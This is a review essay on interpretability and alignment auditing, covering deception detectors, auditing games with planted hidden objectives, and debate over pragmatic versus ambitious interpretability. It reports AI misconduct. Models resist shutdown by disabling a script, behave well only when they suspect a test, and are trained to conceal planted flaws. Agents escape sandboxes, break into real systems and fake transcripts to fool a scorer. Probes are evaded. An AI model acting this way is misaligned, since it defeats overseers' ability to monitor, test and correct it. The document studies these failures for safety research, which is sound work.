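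When a developer does argue that a problem is absent, it relies on much more than detection. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls unknown severe misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and its tests of them. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects.

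### Deception has no answer key

To measure sensitivity, researchers need cases where they already know the problem is present. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they don't have enough such cases for deception. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Many apparent examples may be simpler behavior.

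It can be hard to tell whether a behaviour is deliberate deception or a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a learned rule, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this model may therefore miss one that plans to deceive.

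Researchers often create test cases for deception detectors by giving a model a fictional role in which it lies, but the model may then only be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may not be one. If researchers accept only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive, they can't tell whether their detector responds to deception or just to text about it.

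Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody could currently demonstrate this, and that a company would want a demonstration before it stopped a deployment because of an alarm. They are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their words. More natural cases have appeared since they wrote. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Someone still has to establish the motive in each case before it can be used as a test.

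### Nanda's argument

In 2025 Neel Nanda argued that interpretability won't reliably find deception in superintelligent AI. He was answering an argument he had once accepted, that a deceptive model can easily fake its behaviour but not its internal computation, so people will have to rely on interpretability to know whether to trust it. Nanda agrees that behaviour can mislead. He denies that looking inside avoids problems just as serious, for these reasons:

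1. Trusting a superintelligent system would take a very reliable method, perhaps one with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.
2. The tools make errors. They leave part of the activations unexplained, and researchers misinterpret some of what they find.
3. Nobody has a true account of a large model to compare the results with, so researchers can't measure how much they miss.
4. Models seem to contain some tidy structure and a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but isn't sure.
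5. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to cover nearly all of it, and nobody knows whether 99% would be enough.
6. Most of the best results come from small or outdated models. Extending them would probably take a lot of work by AI systems, which could introduce further errors.
7. A capable enough model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

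The sixth reason is weaker than it was, since researchers have now used translated activations and other tools on Anthropic's recent production models. The second and third still hold up well. The argument depends mostly on the fifth. In response to it, a commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Nanda agreed in principle that a strict enough form of understanding might allow this, but he worried that the exact strengths of supposedly understood features could carry hidden information, and that many individually understandable pieces could do something unexpected together.

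Another commenter thought people need to know only whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. This would be much easier, since a detector that always misses half the cases can still show a trend. But the trend is reliable only if the share of missed cases stays the same, and Nanda's seventh reason is that this share may grow as models become more capable.

One reply to the seventh reason is that developers train a model's outputs intensively to seem friendly but put much less pressure on its activations, so the activations may remain informative for longer. This is plausible as long as developers don't train models to produce reassuring readings.

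A third commenter pointed to a linear probe that caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in one set of tests, with a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of unrelated conversations. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models. He thought such confidence might be possible in a well-studied setting with known answers, which deception mostly lacks.

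Nanda's argument undermines any inference from a clean scan to a safe system, but it doesn't refute the 2027 goal. A method that found 80% of serious problems in today's models would detect "most" of them and still fall far short of 99.9% on a superintelligent one. Amodei also wanted to use scans alongside other techniques. Nanda is unsure how far to extend his argument, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

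### Combining imperfect methods

Nanda thinks black-box methods are no more reliable than interpretability, so he recommends using both. A probe that needs little compute could run on every conversation and trigger a more intensive check when it fires. Interpretability tools could help testers stop a model from representing its situation as a test, so that they can see how it behaves without that representation. Researchers could also use these tools to find possible explanations for odd behaviour, which they would then test by other means.

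The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, only 4% of problems escape both, but if they miss the same problems, 20% still escape. Acting when either detector fires also raises the false alarm rate. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of harmless cases, at least one will flag 9.75% of them. Acting only when both fire would cut this to 0.25%, but would miss 36% of problems.

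Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattacks. Their system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Disguised attacks also remained a serious problem for both detectors. Combining detectors helps least against an opponent that looks for cases they all miss, as a deceptive model could.

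### Whether detection needs full understanding

Google's probes show that finding a known problem doesn't require full understanding. Nobody has explained how Gemini represents a cyberattack, but the probes work because a pattern in its activations reliably accompanies one. In the easiest case for a deception detector, every deceptive act would activate the same feature, and researchers could find that feature without knowing anything about the rest of the model.

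Smith and colleagues explain why a model may have no feature specific to deception. A chess program can often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without representing discovered attacks internally. The attacks emerge from its search through possible moves. An opponent can learn to expect them, but no probe will find a part of the program that represents them. A model's deception could similarly emerge from general planning.

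Unlike detecting most problems, ruling out every problem requires an account of the whole model, as Shah argued, or at least a general reason to dismiss the parts nobody has examined.

It is less obvious whether full understanding would be enough. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) doubt that understanding only the mechanisms would be enough. "Deception" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, while a circuit describes the steps of a computation, and nobody has a general way to translate one description into the other. Sometimes the link is simple, as with the direction for refusal. Other cases may resemble the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way these are organised.

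As a commenter pointed out, a probe trained on labelled examples doesn't need to solve this problem, but someone still has to decide which examples to label as deceptive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewards the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The first model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor doesn't detect this.

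Someone with a complete account of this model could trace the path from an applicant's nationality to the harsher wording. They could also work out whether changing the monitor would change the wording, which would help distinguish planning from an automatic response. They would still have to decide how much of that sensitivity counts as deception. That decision matters less for the applicants, since the summaries are unfair either way.

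## Scoring detection with planted problems

Researchers can test how well a method finds flaws by planting a problem, which means deliberately training a flaw into a model. They then know the right answer in advance, which avoids disputes over what counts as a flaw. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the flaw is use the method to try to find it. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the method's sensitivity.

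### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Its target was a language model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when the high score was a mistake. Reward models are separate networks that rate a language model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the target based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe how its builders planted the aim. The builders first added invented documents to its training text about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model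 to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The target therefore had dozens of odd habits with one explanation. To win, investigators had to discover the aim behind the habits, not just notice one, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams did so. If this is the exercise that Amodei mentioned, interpretability tools helped only some of them.

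People can't play the game again once they know the answer, but AI agents can play any number of times. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents, so the SAE may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data.

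Developers have their own training data, so searching it is a valid way to find a flaw, but it may not always work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the data behind a real flaw might be extremely rare, or that the flaw might not come from any particular data.

### Winning without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether translating activations into English could make up for missing training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder to do the translation for this target, using only generic text. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the translated activations throughout its reply, and found the habit described there as a known reward-model bias.

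Agents with these translations won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even those that had other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on generic text didn't help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The translations also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did well without translations and gained nothing from them. They also did better than agents with access to all the data, which tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and searched there.

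The test conditions favoured the translations somewhat. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work on this target had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read and could miss the aim, which didn't appear in translations from a later layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against their own grading of 22 reports and then kept them fixed, which is reasonable, but they had also built the tool.

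In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that find planted behaviour from a model's weights by comparing each neuron in the flawed model with the same neuron before the flawed training. Their targets included models with backdoors, models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from hidden signals in their training data. The methods need a copy of the earlier model, so a fair black-box comparison would let the auditor question both versions too.

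### Fifty-six flawed models

A tool may do well on one target for reasons specific to that target. Bricken and colleagues also built a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with so small a sample, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, others invent citations about AI safety, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour comes in four versions because the researchers used two methods to plant it and two to hide it.

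To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models then often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers had another model rewrite these admissions to remove anything revealing. For the weaker concealment, they trained the flawed models on the rewritten answers, and for the stronger one they also penalised the original admissions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the stronger method cut the admission rate of models trained on documents from 51% to 2%.

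The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on every target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

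Three of the tools have a manual form, in which the investigator writes each prompt itself, and an automated form, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Text completion makes the target continue plain text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its answer.

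| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that identified the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Automated text completion | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6 |
| Manual form of any of these three | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that runs test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3 |

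The best tool, automated text completion, succeeded in about 85% of runs on targets trained on documents. Its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on targets trained on conversations. A model trained on documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text, so much of the tool's success may come from recovering training material, as with the SAE in the 2025 game.

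The five tools that use activations did best on targets that were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on those targets.

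The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 targets, all with the weaker concealment, so the tools may fit such targets unusually well. This may explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because half of those 12 had learned from conversations, and activation tools made little difference on targets of that type.

Another reason may be that several of the activation tools read the target's activations on only 50 generic prompts, where a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may leave no trace. None of the activation tools helped find the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers, but automated user sampling helped in 29 of 32 runs on targets with the weaker concealment. The targets wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how the targets treated people from different companies.

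### Good evidence that doesn't help the investigator

Some tools reveal relevant evidence when researchers test them alone but don't improve the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The investigator never tried manual text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had manual prefilling, it often prefilled words the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing. The automated versions of both tools avoid these problems by generating the prompts for the investigator.

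A tool can also distract the investigator. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Steering toward honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

The investigator may not think of the right explanation even when it has the right evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the investigator responded to it by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

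The gap matters because a benchmark score depends on the tool, the investigator and the budget. A more capable agent might have followed up the programming clue, but it might also have found more through chat alone. It therefore isn't clear that better investigators would make activation tools look better relative to chat alone.

### Guessing without a penalty

AuditBench measures sensitivity but not false alarms. Every target model has a planted behaviour. The investigator must submit ten guesses, so it cannot report that a model seems fine, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. The scoring also ignores real quirks that Llama 3.3 had before anyone modified it, so a guess that correctly describes one would count as wrong.

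To train an auditor, Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, planted behaviours in the target model's system prompt, which is much faster than training them into the model. When they rewarded the auditor for findings that looked concerning, it learned to manufacture alarming ones, and when they rewarded it for naming the planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

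Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by giving the auditor some targets with nothing planted in them. They found these clean targets necessary to keep false alarms rare. With clean targets in half of the training, an auditor based on Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. A benchmark for detection could also include clean models and let investigators answer that they found nothing.

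### Whether planted flaws leave clearer marks

The planted behaviours in AuditBench come from brief training on one subject, whereas a natural flaw may build up from many small influences. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) that narrow training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. For some models trained on invented documents, simple interpretability methods could reveal what the documents were about. An agent that compared activations from before and after the training also identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model.

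The activation tools in AuditBench had weak results despite the clear marks that planted flaws leave, probably because the tools examined only the finished model. The marks are easiest to see when that model is compared with its earlier version. A developer can make this comparison when a flaw enters during a known stage of training, but it is less useful when the same stage also changes thousands of other things.

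In AuditBench, success also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Some natural flaws may be easier to find than the ones in AuditBench, since models usually aren't trained to hide natural flaws when questioned. These results therefore don't establish that natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

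*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) uses a subtler kind of planted problem. When one model learns from another model's answers, it can inherit unwanted traits even after researchers remove the training documents that obviously show them. The testbed has one set of such answers with a planted trait and another without it, and the paper reports that a method called GradDiff can identify the trait without being told what to look for. Because the evidence is spread over many ordinary-looking documents, a tool can't succeed just by finding one that reveals the trait.

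### Flaws that nobody would think to plant

A judge can mark a guess as right only if someone has written down the answer, so planted problems are limited to ones people can already describe. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench fits in a sentence, and its builders already considered each one worth worrying about. Anthropic found in a January 2026 test that its pre-release checks could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but that flaw is even easier to imagine than those in AuditBench.

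The results for Petri suggest that a tool built around a narrow view of what can go wrong may detect some problems much better than others. Its standard scenarios mostly give the target high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Investigators with Petri's transcripts recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Petri would have ranked far above plain chat on a benchmark made up of behaviours like excessive deference.

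One way to avoid choosing the flaws is to collect odd behaviour that models already show. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE for this purpose:

1. It gives a model a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the rate of the behaviour.
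4. An independent judge checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the open model Gemma made a coding mistake, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Because the explanation may be partly wrong, the researchers score against the measured effect of each edit, which is definite even though nobody planted the behaviour.

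Karvonen and colleagues then asked other models to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some predictors were given only the conversation, while others could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

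The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which a reader could already see in the conversation, but almost never stated that the first had caused the second. In the coding example, the natural language autoencoder gave a useful clue about how the model had interpreted the parameter names. In other examples, its output left out the key information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

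This is the most direct evidence that success on planted problems may not carry over to natural ones, but the experiment changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while these predictors already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Activation tools might be more useful for a behaviour that a model conceals, because the conversation would then give a reader less evidence.

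### Moving from one model to another

AuditBench's main results come from a single base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that tools may perform differently on other models. They also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

There is some evidence that auditing skill can carry over from one kind of planted problem to another. The auditor that Rosu and Wang trained on behaviours in system prompts also did well on AuditBench, where the behaviours are in the weights and the auditor works with different software. In April 2026 Anthropic described introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, and found that they worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows transfer to flaws that arose by accident.

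### What a score supports

A benchmark score is most useful as evidence for comparing tools. If two tools are tested on the same targets with the same investigator and budget, and one finds many more planted behaviours of every type, that is a good reason to try it first on an unmodified model. The advantage should hold across planting methods, which is not the case for automated text completion. A score should also be reported alongside the result of talking to the model without the tool or, for predictions like those in CHIVE, of only reading the transcript, so that readers can tell what the tool added.

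The score measures how often a tool finds planted problems, which may differ from how often it would find a flaw in an unmodified model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit finds flaws as often as automated text completion did on the easiest targets, 86.6% of the time, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1.5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest targets, it falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which of these targets, if any, the new model resembles.

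A positive finding depends much less on the score. If a tool with a poor record leads an auditor to suspect that a model treats one company's employees differently, the auditor can still change the employer's name in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

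## Whether to judge interpretability by depth or by usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should still aim to explain whole networks or whether it is enough for its tools to be useful. For example, an auditor who uses a tool to form a suspicion about a model, and can confirm it by changing one word in a prompt, may not care how the tool works. The dispute intensified in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it no longer pursued near-complete reverse-engineering.

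In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. They don't rule out that the more ambitious goal could work with enough time, but they advise more researchers to work now on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to measure progress on proxy tasks.

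### What makes a good proxy task

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real aim, which the team calls the North Star. For example, the aim might be to stop future models from recognising that they are being tested. Researchers can't study those models yet, but they can try to suppress this recognition in a current model and measure how its behaviour changes.

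Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make them more confident of progress toward the aim. The reconstruction scores they once used for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed this test.

Even a good proxy can become unreliable once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends repeatedly testing a method on different kinds of data, asking what the proxy would miss, and replacing it when it no longer tracks the aim.

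*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, broadly supports the team's approach but describes this drift as a risk throughout. The remedy is also limited when the aim concerns models that don't exist yet, because nobody can measure how far the proxy has drifted from that aim.

Proxy tasks can be broad. Nanda and colleagues count the 2025 auditing game as one because investigators had to work out what was going on inside a model. A prediction that could turn out false also counts, if understanding the phenomenon matters for the aim. By that rule, the OpenAI team's correct prediction that long lists would confuse its bracket-counting circuit was the right kind of test, although the circuit has no obvious relevance to safety.

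*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that researchers can't measure both usefulness and understanding, because usefulness crowds out understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbaliser can describe thoughts the model never had. Both faults are real, but the autoencoders helped agents win an auditing game, so they have passed at least one test of usefulness.

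### Trying simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are too fond of elaborate techniques. They recommend spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

They did this when they investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

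Gemini's written reasoning suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behavior looks like self-preservation. After reading this reasoning, the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. They ended their investigation there and didn't examine the model's activations.

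The change to the prompt is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in this setting, but it doesn't explain how the model chose between them. The researchers got their hypothesis from the model's written reasoning, so the same approach may work less well on models that write down less of their reasoning.

### Gao's case for depth

Leo Gao responded later that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI's whole interpretability team. He agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks ambitious interpretability already gets it from measures of feature quality and circuit faithfulness, where scores can still improve a lot. DeepMind's team could still ask why better scores should make anyone more confident about AGI, and Gao has two answers.

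His first answer is that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, especially when rival explanations predict the same behaviour. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, but may need many rounds to find the fault. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false.

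He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again. Developers who know why a safeguard works are more likely to notice when the conditions it depends on no longer hold in a new model.

Shone and Dunlap illustrate why it is useful to know how a safeguard works. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models did worse on a test of that knowledge, which suggests that the training had worked. But comparing neurons before and after the training indicated that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, in some cases with a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who relied on the test score would have had false confidence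 in the safeguard. Still, Shone and Dunlap only had to make this comparison, which is far less than fully explaining the model.

Evidence that deep knowledge will transfer to future systems is harder to find. Nanda and colleagues reply that much of what the field studies doesn't transfer well either, and suggest concentrating on topics that have stayed relevant for years, such as superposition. Less than a year later, Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the image network that convinced much of the field. If he is right, even a topic that both sides regarded as basic science was a poor example of lasting knowledge.

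Gao wants to work up to larger models gradually. He hopes that better measures could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. A commenter on his essay adds that pragmatic methods may eventually stop helping, because training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever sets the signal off. A deeper account might let developers correct the cause instead. This hope is reasonable but untested, because nobody yet has a full account of a large model's mechanism.

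The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rohin Shah considers full human understanding unattainable, but he still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems. Nanda and colleagues say that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but they expect too many people to choose it because many researchers enjoy it most.

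A commenter on the DeepMind essay objects that this way of choosing projects discourages important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Historical examples support both views, but they don't settle which kind of work would help most if powerful AI is only a few years away.

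### Curiosity, and the models in between

Nanda and colleagues accept research driven by curiosity, within limits. They advise starting with a realistic model and setting a time limit, which is about two weeks for their own team. When the time is up, researchers should look for a task on which their new insight helps. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely. According to the DeepMind essay, the team takes an interesting question or an odd behaviour and experiments with features, probes, steering and prefilled answers until it finds out what is happening. Lindsey regards objective tasks as a useful final check but not much help before then, and is wary of focusing too much on them. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful and think its record justifies this freedom, but they doubt that most researchers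 could do as well. One team's success is weak evidence for the method in general, because researchers rarely write up exploratory projects that led nowhere.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) complains instead that researchers neglect models that are only slightly complex. Its AlgZoo collection of such models is an attempt to fill this gap, and no one has yet fully explained one of them, which has just 432 weights. DeepMind's rules would discourage this work, because the team holds projects on toy models to a higher standard. Such models may have quirks that don't occur in advanced ones.

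Both positions are partly right. A method that explains a network of 432 weights may well fail on a language model, so success would prove little about the systems people use. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't explain so small a network is unlikely to fully explain one with billions of weights. Such a failure would matter a great deal to Gao, but much less to someone who only wants a tool that catches one kind of misbehaviour.

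### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability is an audit that Lindsey's team carried out in 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites Anthropic's report that Sonnet took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios but said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them.

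The team wanted to know how Sonnet would behave without the suspicion that it was being tested, so they steered the model away from that suspicion using directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one of the simplest pairs, one prompt introduced a fictional scenario and the other a real one.

Sonnet then mentioned tests less often, and the harmful actions returned with some directions. The highest rates were 8% to 9%, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering along random directions neither reduced the talk of tests nor brought back the harmful actions, so general damage from steering is an unlikely explanation.

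Interpretability clearly added something here, because the original test had given a misleadingly good result. But the 8% figure comes from the settings with the largest effect, and the original result of zero is also uncertain. Even if the scenarios were independent, zero cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so some of the lower steered rates may not differ from the original result.

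The 8% figure also doesn't estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to elicit misbehavior and a steering direction can change more than the model's representation of being tested. Comparison with random directions doesn't rule out such changes, because those directions are unlikely to contain the other differences between fictional and real scenarios.

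The audit also couldn't establish why recognising a test improved the model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues write that Sonnet deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under both explanations, misbehaviour would rise when steering suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the steering experiment can't distinguish between them. Sonnet's predecessor had taken the harmful action about 11% of the time, which suggests that the new model was no worse, even at its highest rate under steering.

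In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week as the essay, Nanda argues that the long effort to reverse-engineer networks contributed nothing to this result. Subtracting the difference between a pair of prompts was enough, and SAEs did no better. This is a fair judgment of the specific tools, but the method relies on the older finding that models often represent concepts as directions, which came from people trying to understand representations rather than to audit anything.

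### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested, so researchers knew what to suppress. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it is a harder case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases in translated activations during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Translating activations also helped them diagnose other problems, including the one with the rigged calculation tool.

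The researchers also checked their findings by other means, including different interpretability techniques and varied prompts. The agreement between methods makes it much more likely that the unwritten recognition was real, but it doesn't show how much that recognition improved the model's conduct during the audit. Measuring that would take something like the Sonnet experiment, with misbehaviour compared before and after suppressing the recognition. The Opus 4.6 audit was therefore better at finding this obstacle to testing than at correcting for it.

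### Investigating real incidents

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda predicted that developers would eventually catch a model doing something alarming, such as putting a security flaw into important monitoring code. They would then need to establish rigorously what had happened and why, because the model might have been confused. Such incidents occurred the following summer.

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and the messages the agents posted for one another. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.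 OpenAI's report didn't contain them either.

As far as the published record goes, interpretability added nothing. METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it, so nobody could repeat the events to read its activations.

The incident is a problem for both sides of the dispute. According to OpenAI, a system that monitors written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. This supports trying the simple method first. But METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale fakery, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

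Activations would be a useful second source in such a case, since editing a transcript doesn't change the computation behind it. But activations can be manipulated too. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to the decision. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it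 covered.

Investigators can test part of such an explanation by rerunning the scenario with changes. The UK AI Security Institute did this for an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the idea that the model would have held back if someone had told it the truth. But the model may not have believed what it was told, and examining its internals could help check that.

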